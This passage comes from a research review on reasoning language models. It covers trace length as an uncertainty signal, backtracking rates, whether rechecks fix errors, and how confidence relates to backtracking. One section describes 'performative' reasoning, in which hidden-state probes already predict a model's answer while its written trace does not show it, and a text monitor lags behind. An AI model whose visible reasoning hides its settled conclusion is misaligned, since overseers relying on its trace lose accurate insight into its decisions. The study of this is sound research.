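| Easy | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
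| Hard | 2 | 6,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

Across both questions, the right attempts average (9 × 1,000 + 2 × 6,000) / 11, or about 1,909 tokens. The wrong attempts average (1 × 2,000 + 8 × 8,000) / 9, or about 7,333 tokens. The gap is about 5,424 tokens overall, but only 1,000 on the easy question and 2,000 on the hard one.

Difficulty would produce a gap even if right and wrong attempts at the same question were equally long. If both took the midpoint of their actual lengths, 1,500 tokens on the easy question and 7,000 on the hard one, right attempts would average 2,500 tokens overall and wrong ones 6,389, because most right attempts are at the easy question and most wrong ones at the hard question. That gap of 3,889 tokens is 72 per cent of the original. The other 28 per cent, about 1,535 tokens, comes from length differences between right and wrong attempts at the same question. The split depends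 on the lengths assumed. With each question's actual average length, 1,100 and 7,600 tokens, difficulty accounts for 85 per cent.

### Length as a confidence score

A user who sees only one response can treat its length as a warning. Devic, Peale and colleagues tested this in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), using six reasoning models and ten sets of questions. For OpenThinker2-32B, a model trained on other models' traces, length separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

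Across all the models, thinking length scored within 0.02 to 0.03 of verbalized confidence at predicting correctness. Putting the two scores on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models. Length therefore contains some information about correctness that the model's stated confidence lacks.

This doesn't show that a model thinks longer when it is unsure. In the example with two questions, length would still have an AUROC of about 0.85 if right and wrong attempts at the same question were equally long, because a wrong attempt would usually be at the hard question and a right one at the easy question, so the wrong attempt would usually be longer.

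Devic and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation using 10,000 math problems that another language model had graded for difficulty. Length still did better than chance among problems of the same grade. But a problem's grade is only a rough guide to how hard OpenThinker2 finds it, so some differences in difficulty remained within each grade. Both length and verbalized confidence became less informative on difficult problems that the model mostly got wrong.

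The link might also be a by-product of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides each response's contribution by its length, so it penalizes a wrong answer less per token if the answer is long. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without this division. Length reached an average AUROC of 0.59 either way, compared with 0.56 before training. The link therefore does not require this division, although it was weak in this model under both methods.

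A long trace does not always show uncertainty in its token probabilities. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares ways of predicting accuracy from a trace, using Qwen3-30B-Thinking on several benchmarks. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of −0.66 with trace length but almost none with the average log-probability of the tokens. On another, longer traces were less accurate (correlation −0.87), and so were traces made of more probable tokens (−0.86). Length may therefore identify errors that the model makes while assigning high probability to each token.

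### Uncertainty before the trace begins

Measuring a model's uncertainty before it starts thinking would rule out any effect of the trace on that uncertainty, but it can't explain why one attempt at a question is longer than another. Before the first token of the trace, the model has processed the same text in every attempt, so its hidden states and answer uncertainty are the same. The attempts diverge only because the software draws different tokens. If uncertainty makes some attempts longer than others, that uncertainty must arise during the trace.

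Initial uncertainty could still explain differences in thinking length between questions, since it is related to whether the model will answer correctly. *Think or Not?* (2025), a study of reasoning models' thinking efficiency, measured the entropy of QwQ-32B's answers before any reasoning and found that it was lower on questions the model went on to answer correctly.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate from 0 to 1 whether they knew how to solve a problem, and told them not to work on it first. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but not consistently with shorter reasoning. Some models wrote more on the problems they rated higher, and others wrote less. Cao and colleagues conclude that models can monitor their chances of success but don't use this to control their effort.

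That conclusion may be too strong. The result is evidence against the idea that a model estimates its chances of answering correctly at the start and sets its thinking length to match. But as with the difficulty ratings Liu and colleagues collected, length may still respond to doubts that arise during the reasoning.

Cao and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating after each attempt. The ratings often varied little across attempts at the same problem and didn't reliably identify the best answer. Length was more informative in tests by Hassid and colleagues, where the longest of 20 attempts was clearly worse than a random one. The two studies used different models and problems, so they don't directly compare the two signals. Still, a model's stated confidence may depend mostly on the question, while the length of the trace also depends on how a particular attempt went.

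*When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) describes a more direct test of whether a model decides to keep thinking. The researchers began the trace with a sentence in which the model states that it has finished thinking, then checked whether the model answered or resumed thinking anyway. They also measured the sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the words lower probability. Models resumed thinking more often on harder test sets, and the researchers concluded that high perplexity precedes the decision to resume.

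This suggests that a model's state before the trace affects whether it thinks at all. But the test sets ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, so the perplexity may just reflect difficulty. Perplexity also measures how poorly a particular sentence fits the context. A model trained to write long solutions to competition problems might assign a low probability to "I have finished thinking" there, whether or not it was unsure of the answer.

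### Thinking changes confidence

Thinking length can also affect the model's confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025) showed this in *Read Your Own Mind* by controlling the length of the trace. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 questions and a fixed thinking budget. When the model would have stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they ended the trace when the budget ran out. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent.

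Without any reasoning, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.72 with a budget of 200 tokens and to about 0.80 with several hundred. Average confidence stayed near 95 per cent for right answers but fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones.

The questions that only required recalling a fact are the most informative, because thinking barely changed accuracy on them. Accuracy went from 51 per cent with no reasoning to 53 per cent with 200 tokens, while the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The confidence scores therefore didn't improve just because more answers were right.

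Podolak and Verma argue that the model can't read its uncertainty directly and has to write out alternatives before it can report how sure it is. To support this, they gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely each candidate answer was to be the final one. At the longest budget, the entropy of its estimates separated right from wrong answers about as well as R1-Distill's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85.

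However, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57. The uncertainty was also present before the model reasoned. When Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers per question without reasoning, the entropy over those answers predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.88. The model's stated confidence didn't reflect this uncertainty until it had reasoned.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found a similar effect in more models. They compared six reasoning models with conventional versions on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set may be a copying error.

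Yoon and colleagues cut the trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer at each cut, to track how its confidence changed. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as the trace went on, while the conventional models' did not. In one example the model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

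The content of the trace mattered as well as its length. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to remove backtracking and alternatives, leaving only the reasoning that led to the final answer. The model then answered again from the edited traces. On TriviaQA its accuracy hardly changed, but the average gap between its stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 4 to 16 percentage points. The edited traces were also shorter, which may explain part of the increase. But adding "Wait" to finished traces to lengthen them did not necessarily improve calibration.

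This is compatible with Podolak and Verma's results, where the largest gains came from going from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens. A trace that considers the main alternatives may give the model most of what it needs to judge its answer, and more checking may add little.

More thinking can also make a model less likely to recognize that a question has no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study that relates simple decision rules to uncertainty, used five prompts that asked for increasing deliberation. It reports that models recognized indeterminate questions 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly, but 62.1 per cent of the time with the most deliberation. Accuracy on control questions hardly changed.

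### Which way the influence runs

These experiments show why a correlation between long traces and low confidence isn't enough to establish what causes it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model thinks for 200 or 2,000 tokens. During the longer trace, the model comes across more alternatives, and it becomes less sure of its wrong answers, as R1-Distill did. Long traces would then end with lower average confidence, even though the model's uncertainty had no effect on their length.

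The same correlation could arise if uncertainty lengthens the trace instead. A model might find two plausible answers early and keep thinking because it can't decide between them. Its trace will then be long, but its final confidence will be low only if it is still undecided when it stops. If it has settled on an answer, a study that measures confidence only at the end would miss the uncertainty that prolonged the trace, and so could underestimate how much models respond to doubt.

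Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, can also lengthen a trace after the model has reached the correct reasoning. In one example from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the original model wrote a short solution. A heavily quantized version reached the correct reasoning early but then produced words such as "wait", which opened new branches and delayed the end of the trace.

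Such words were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable next tokens when token entropy was high as when it was low. Compression might cause extra rechecking by disturbing those probabilities, even if the model is no less sure of its answer. It might also make the model less sure, and thinking length alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

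## How often models backtrack and whether it corrects errors

Estimates of how often reasoning models backtrack range from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because researchers count different events. When a model backtracks after proposing an answer, it usually returns to the same answer and rarely corrects a wrong one.

### Three ways of detecting a backtrack

The simplest way to measure backtracking is to search for words that signal it. Cheng and colleagues looked for seven words, including "wait", "but", "hmm" and "maybe", immediately after each answer proposal. In three 32B models, one of these words followed 52 to 62 per cent of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but less than 2 per cent of final proposals. Part of this gap is true by definition, because the model proposes no further answer after a final proposal. The rate also varied by problem set, from about 40 per cent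 on GSM8K to between 67 and 78 per cent on the 2026 AIME.

*The Value Axis* (2026), a study of whether hidden states encode being on the right track, searches whole traces for 13 backtracking phrases and flags 1,584 of 4,550 AIME traces (35 per cent). Longer traces have more chances to contain one of the phrases, and 83 per cent of the flagged traces reached 2,000 tokens, compared with 45 per cent of the others.

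Keyword counts are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring how often models backtrack. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) call their count a surface measure and use it only for comparison. When predicting the products of chemical reactions, Qwen3-8B used a backtracking phrase in every trace, while Kimi K3 used one in 11 per cent of traces. But the researchers had asked Kimi K3 for concise traces and shown it the correct product, so it had little to reconsider.

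Another method is to have a language model label the trace, but the result then depends on the definition in its instructions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines backtracking as abandoning or correcting an earlier idea and adopting a new one, so a check that confirms a result doesn't count. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider category, "review", which covers any passage that checks, restates or discards earlier material without advancing the solution. The labelling model in that study agreed with human labels 90 per cent of the time.

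Researchers can also measure backtracking by comparing the successive answers in a trace, rather than by its wording. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, use a language model to extract every candidate answer from a trace and a program to mark each one right or wrong. They call everything between two consecutive candidates a reflection. This method shows whether a reflection changed the answer, but it misses any backtracking before the first answer.

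The backtracking rate for the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 ranges from 11 to 100 per cent, depending on how it is measured. The trace has nine sentences and three answer proposals: 53, 47 and 47 again. A marker follows two of the three proposals, or 67 per cent. A judge that counts only replaced ideas would find one backtrack in nine sentences, or 11 per cent. The answer changes in one of the two steps between proposals, or 50 per cent. A search of whole traces would flag this one, for a rate of 100 per cent.

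### Clusters of backtracks

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, counts backtracks, meaning revisions of intermediate reasoning steps. An automated annotation pipeline divided the traces into chunks and found backtracks in only 3 to 10 per cent of them. These were strongly clustered, so a chunk was much more likely to be a backtrack if its neighbours were.

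The paper then tests what predicts a backtrack. Surface features of the text reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on hidden states did better, both at detecting a backtrack in progress and at predicting one in the next step. The best probe caught 47 per cent of backtracks while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of other chunks. If 5 per cent of chunks were backtracks, then in 1,000 chunks this probe would flag about 24 of the 50 backtracks and about 48 of the 950 other chunks, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

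The paper concludes that backtracking reflects a structured internal state rather than just surface cues in the wording. The probes suggest that a backtrack is partly under way before the model writes a marker such as "wait". However, hidden states also encode the text so far, so a probe may outperform the chosen surface features by picking up patterns in the text that they miss. The result also doesn't show that the internal state is uncertainty, because a habit of writing "wait" after certain kinds of step would be visible in hidden states too.

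In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined where the clusters fall. They had Qwen3-8B make 100 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking switched off, then scored each line of the 6,000 traces for how strongly that line backtracked. They counted lines scoring above a threshold as backtracks and grouped backtracks into a burst if each began within 500 words of the one before. The table shows results for fairly low thresholds and includes only bursts of two or more backtracks.

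| | AIME 2024: right | AIME 2024: wrong | AIME 2025: right | AIME 2025: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length (words) | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Median position of first backtrack (words) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 2,500 |
| Bursts per trace | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Share of backtracks in bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% | 76–79% | 91–92% |
| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

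Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that correct reasoning can include early, isolated repairs, while backtracks in wrong traces persist and cluster late. The evidence for late backtracking in wrong traces is fairly strong. Near the end, a line in a wrong trace was about four or five times as likely to be a backtrack as a line in a correct trace. The greater length of wrong traces doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison matches traces by relative position.

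The claim that correct traces contain early, isolated repairs is weaker. The first backtrack came after fewer words in correct traces, but those traces were much shorter. On AIME 2024, it came about 35 per cent of the way through a typical correct trace and 20 per cent of the way through a typical incorrect one. Most backtracks in correct traces also came in bursts. Incorrect traces had more bursts, but both kinds had roughly one per 3,000 words. This rate is approximate because it divides an average by a median, but it suggests that the number of bursts mostly reflects length.

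Problem difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, because the averages pool all problems. A trace cut off by a length limit may still contain backtracks in its last lines, while a trace that ends by itself has usually reached a final answer. The study has no human labels to check the scores against.

Wrong traces were longer and had more bursts in every combination of model and test set the researchers tried, including those with Qwen3.5-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The difference was small on the science questions of GPQA, where Qwen3-8B averaged 1.05 bursts in wrong traces and 0.77 in right ones.

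Hassid and colleagues counted keywords and also found fewer backtracks in correct traces than in wrong ones, for every model and test set. Feng and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing 16 traces of the same question. In most of the ten models they tested, traces with a larger share of review were less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more accurate. Question difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the link between backtracking and error. But the link doesn't show that backtracking causes errors, because a model has more to review when an attempt has already gone wrong.

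### How often a recheck fixes the answer

Kang and colleagues measured how rechecking affects answers in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 traces per model on five sets of math problems. More than 90 per cent of rechecks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Cheng and colleagues' traces are similarly repetitive. They propose an answer about eight times each, but about 87 per cent of them contain only one distinct answer.

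The table compares the first answer with the final one for five of Kang and colleagues' models, averaged over the test sets.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
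| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |

The 2 per cent figure understates how useful rechecking is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right and can't be corrected. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8 per cent of the time and its final answer 15.3 per cent, so rechecking removed about 19 per cent of the errors, after subtracting any new ones. The same calculation gives 14 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 8 per cent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

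Rechecking seems to work much better on easier problems. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2 per cent at the first answer to 97.4 at the last, which removes two thirds of the errors. On the 2024 AIME it rose only from 81.7 to 82.1. Arithmetic slips may be easier to catch than a mistaken approach to a hard problem. But some of the gain on MATH500 may be an artefact of how answers were extracted. People who checked a sample judged about 6 per cent of the extractions wrong. If the extraction takes an intermediate number for the first answer, the model will appear to correct itself when it gives its actual answer.

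Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, report that rechecking introduces errors more often than it corrects them. They compared the first solution in each trace with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution 0.9 to 7.1 per cent of the time and replaced a right one with a wrong one 13 to 21 per cent of the time.

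The two studies conflict even for the same model on the same problems. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, Jiang and colleagues found that 15.5 per cent of the remaining cases went from right to wrong and only 5.4 per cent from wrong to right, while Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 67.9 to 70.8 per cent. This may be because Kang and colleagues looked at the final answer, while Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions. If the first solution is right, the second is wrong and the third returns to the first answer, the later solutions contain an error but the final answer is right. Users receive the final answer, so Kang and colleagues' comparison is the better guide to whether rechecking helps.

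*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found few useful corrections. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers after checking them, all by changing the formatting. QwQ fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning, and the models rarely tried to work out why an attempt had failed.

The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct, cut each trace after the first wrong answer, and asked for a fuller reflection, including the cause of any failure and a change of strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62, so they could fix many errors they normally left alone. However, asking about a failure hints to the model that it made a mistake, and the test included no right answers, which the models might have changed to wrong ones.

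Rechecking can discard right answers, at least in the small chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues trained. When they told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points, depending on the stage of training. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2, a newer model, monitors its own work more effectively, so the figures for R1 and QwQ may understate what later models can do.

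### Reversals in hidden vectors

Reversals helped more in a model that reasons without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces any text. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its last layers can turn the hidden state into an answer after any pass. Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions, with the options in 25 different orders, and recorded each option's probability after every pass.

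A case counted as a backtrack if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

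Cui and Ye compare the 72 per cent with a chance level of 25 per cent, which assumes four options. But the figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 per cent, so chance among them would be 33 per cent. The total also means that either the model never abandoned a right answer or Cui and Ye left those cases out. If they did leave them out, the figures don't show how often a reversal replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

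The new answer was right in 52 per cent of backtracks, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher in cases with a backtrack than in those without. By definition, a case with a backtrack ends on the new answer, so accuracy in those cases should be about 52 per cent. If the 34 per cent is a relative difference, accuracy in cases without a backtrack was about 39 per cent. If it is a difference in percentage points, their accuracy would be 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

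These reversals may help more than those in written traces because Huginn's early favourite is so often wrong. It tends to be the option that superficially resembles the question. By contrast, a model that reasons in text usually proposes its first answer after thousands of tokens, and in Kang and colleagues' tests that answer was already right 62 to 89 per cent of the time.

Huginn also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated, and its probabilities stayed spread out when no option was right. This looks like a process that continues until one answer stands out, but the evidence comes from a single small model on questions that Cui and Ye wrote for the purpose.

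### Rechecking an answer and replacing it

In written traces, most backtracks after a first answer are rechecks. A recheck that confirms an answer could still be useful if it showed that the answer was reliable, but for that it would have to catch most errors. Suppose Qwen3-8B corrected 19 per cent of its wrong first answers and changed no others. Out of 1,000 answers, 812 would be right and unchanged, and 153 would be wrong and unchanged. An unchanged answer would therefore be right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for all answers before the recheck.

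Most models also recheck less on harder problems, as the earlier MATH500 solution counts suggested. Six of the eight models in Kang and colleagues' study gave more candidate answers per trace on MATH500 than on either year's AIME, which is much harder. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 on MATH500 and about 4 on the AIME.

Many backtracks seem to make no difference to accuracy. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halved the backtracking rate in several model families without changing their accuracy. Adding backtracking doesn't necessarily help either. When Aneesh and colleagues told their chemistry model to consider alternatives, it used 2.4 times as many backtracking phrases per token but was no more accurate. However, their model had learned from traces with little backtracking, so it may have been worse at using backtracking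 than other reasoning models.

The more valuable kind of backtracking replaces a mistaken step, and much of it may happen before the first answer, where comparing answers can't detect it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts that pointed out errors from early in Qwen3-8B's traces. During its first solution, the model corrected the error 67 per cent of the time. In later solutions, it mostly changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64 per cent) or left the error alone (31 per cent). A model therefore seems to become less able to replace a faulty step once it has built an answer on it.

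*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a way to measure the value of backtracks that come before any answer. It cuts the trace at each "wait", makes the model answer 100 times from that point, and compares the share of correct answers from one "wait" to the next. A backtrack that puts the model on a better path raises that share.

Even when a model replaces an idea, the old one stays in the trace and can affect what follows. Feng and colleagues removed the abandoned branches from wrong traces, and accuracy rose substantially when the model continued from the edited versions. They conclude that models don't fully disregard earlier mistakes after backtracking.

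## Whether backtracking occurs when the model is uncertain

In traces where reasoning models are confident throughout, they backtrack about half as often per step as in other traces. But individual backtracks don't reliably coincide with changes in confidence, and models keep writing "wait" and "but" after their answer has settled. Among attempts at the same problem, the more uncertain ones contain more backtracking on some tasks and less on others.

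Three studies from 2026 provide most of this evidence. They seem to disagree, partly because they measure uncertainty differently and count different events as backtracking.

### Answers that settle early

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA. The researchers treated each paragraph of a trace as a step and predicted the model's final answer at each step in three ways: by forcing the model to answer immediately, by applying a probe to its hidden states, and by giving only the text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

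A probe that reads a single token's hidden state did little better than chance, at 32 per cent. They therefore used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far:

z = W Σₜ αₜ hₜ, where αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and αₜ is its weight. Training fits the vector q, which sets the weights, and the matrix W, which turns the weighted sum into a score for each option. This probe predicted R1's final choice on MMLU with 88 per cent accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace.

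On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were fairly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For example, when R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe assigned over 90 per cent probability to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

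Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model's answer is already predictable from its hidden states but the text doesn't reveal it. They measured this as the difference between how quickly the accuracy of a hidden-state probe and that of a text monitor rose along the trace, with 0 meaning that both rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

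Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option and not to solve the question itself. A model that describes each option before choosing one will therefore look performative, even if nothing it writes is misleading.

The answer also settled later in smaller models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits the idea that a model needs its trace more when questions are hard for it.

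Stopping the trace once the probe is confident roughly measures how much text follows a settled answer. In the body of the paper, stopping R1 at 95 per cent confidence saves 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80 per cent confidence saves 40 per cent on GPQA. Both keep about 97 per cent of the original accuracy. The abstract gives only 30 per cent for GPQA, perhaps because that figure is for a stricter threshold. In an online summary, Boppana and colleagues report that stopping at 95 per cent confidence saves 68 per cent on MMLU and 33 per cent on GPQA for R1, and 61 and 26 per cent for GPT-OSS. The threshold doesn't explain why the two MMLU figures for R1 differ, since both are for 95 per cent confidence.

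### Backtracking in confident traces

The monitor also labelled what Boppana and colleagues call inflection points: backtracks, which explicitly correct earlier reasoning; realizations, which bring a new insight; and reconsiderations, which question earlier reasoning. The researchers classed a trace as confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout the trace. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this condition. The table shows the number of inflection points per step.

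| | R1: confident | R1: other | GPT-OSS: confident | GPT-OSS: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as common per step in the less confident traces, so the greater length of those traces doesn't explain the difference.

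The abstract makes a stronger claim, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that confident traces contained roughly 28 per cent of its steps and 15 per cent of its inflection points. The less confident traces contained the other 85 per cent of inflection points, but mainly because they also contained most of the steps. Not all of them involved large shifts either, since a trace in which the probe's confidence climbs steadily from 85 to 95 per cent would count as less confident.

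The comparison also doesn't control for difficulty. An easy question makes a model more likely to be confident throughout and gives it less to reconsider.

It's also possible that the backtracking lowered the confidence. The probe reads the hidden states of the whole trace so far, including any sentence such as "wait, maybe it's C". If that sentence pulls the probe's confidence below 90 per cent, the backtrack itself moves the trace into the less confident group.

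### Timing within a trace

The order of events could help separate these explanations. If uncertainty causes backtracking, confidence should change before the model backtracks. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the probe's top answer changed by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next. They checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps more often than in stretches without such a change. They also tested the reverse order.

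On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a change in confidence, and GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59 per cent of changes, compared with 35 per cent of stretches without one. On GPQA, R1 showed no such pattern, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a change. In GPT-OSS, inflection points also tended to come before changes in confidence, which suggests that writing out a doubt may sometimes change the answer the model is heading for. Many of these patterns weakened or reversed when the researchers varied the window or the size of change they looked for.

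These results are weak evidence against a link between uncertainty and backtracking, because the test measures changes in confidence rather than low confidence. A model that is split evenly between two answers for 30 steps might backtrack repeatedly without its confidence ever changing by 20 points. The test also seems to count both rises and falls in confidence, although we would expect only falls to trigger doubt. For GPQA, the researchers used a probe trained on MMLU. Its average accuracy on GPQA was 68 per cent for R1 and 51 per cent for GPT-OSS, so some of the changes it registered were probably noise.

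### Strategy shifts in small models

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compared attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. They used reinforcement learning to train small conventional models to reason, and collected over a million traces at different stages of training and sampling temperatures. Most came from versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on cryptic crossword clues, math problems or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. They also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on math.

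A trace counted as having a "reasoning shift" only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "actually" and then materially changed course, for example by rejecting a candidate answer or switching method. A recheck that confirmed the answer didn't count. GPT-4o judged whether the change was real, with instructions to be conservative. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test cases, although individual annotators agreed with each other only about 70 per cent of the time.

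By this definition, about 6 per cent of all traces contained a shift. The table shows the results for the 1.5B models. The last row shows how much the odds of a shift change when a trace's average token entropy rises by one standard deviation, comparing attempts at the same problem.

| | Crosswords | Math | Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a shift | 1.2% | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy with a shift | 20.1% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
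| Accuracy without a shift | 9.6% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
| Odds ratio for entropy | 2.05 | 0.58 | 1.19 |

Across the three tasks, accuracy was 2.6 per cent in traces with a shift and 16.4 per cent in the rest. This exaggerates the difference, because about 83 per cent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The math results are more informative. Traces with a shift were 18 points less accurate, but only about 8 points after controlling for the problem and the temperature. More than half of the raw gap therefore came from the model shifting more often on problems it tended to get wrong. On crosswords, the same controls left no clear effect.

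An odds ratio of 0.58 means shifts became rarer as entropy rose. If the model shifts in 2.6 per cent of its attempts at a math problem, the rate would fall to about 1.5 per cent in attempts with entropy one standard deviation higher. On crosswords, the same increase would raise a rate of 1.2 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Across all three tasks, the odds ratio was 0.77 (p = 0.07), which is only weak evidence of an overall effect and averages over tasks in which the relationship between shifts and entropy ran in opposite directions.

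d'Aliberti and Ribeiro suggest that uncertain math traces tend to wander without making a clear change of plan. The larger models also showed no sign of shifting more when uncertain. At two of the four temperatures, higher entropy reduced the odds of a shift, with ratios of 0.63 and 0.67, and at the other two there was no clear effect.

The positive result on crosswords is less convincing. The prompt instructed the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and it included a worked example that corrects a wrong reading of a clue. One of the shifts that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro print comes from an attempt at the same clue and repeats the example almost word for word, so at least some crossword shifts were copied from the prompt.

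Temperature may also have affected the results for the 1.5B models, because the analysis combined all four temperatures. On crosswords, the model shifted in 2.4 per cent of traces at the highest temperature but in less than 1 per cent at each of the others. Higher temperatures make sampled text more erratic, which could raise both entropy and the number of shifts without any change in the model's uncertainty about its answer.

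The study also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. The paper's text gives R1's shift rate as at most 0.25 per cent, but its tables give about 5 per cent. The tables are more credible because they agree with each other and include the counts, which range from 188 to 207 shifts in 4,000 traces at each temperature. R1 was right in about 20 per cent of traces with a shift and 54 per cent of those without one.

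Even 5 per cent is probably too low for R1's normal behaviour. The math prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, whereas R1 averaged 2,704 on the same problems in Chen and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o was also given only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, so it would have missed any later shifts.

### Prompting the model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found no sign that shifts improve accuracy when a model is uncertain, as measured by entropy. In the fifth of math traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without. The gap was 23 points in the other traces. They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for models to correct themselves.

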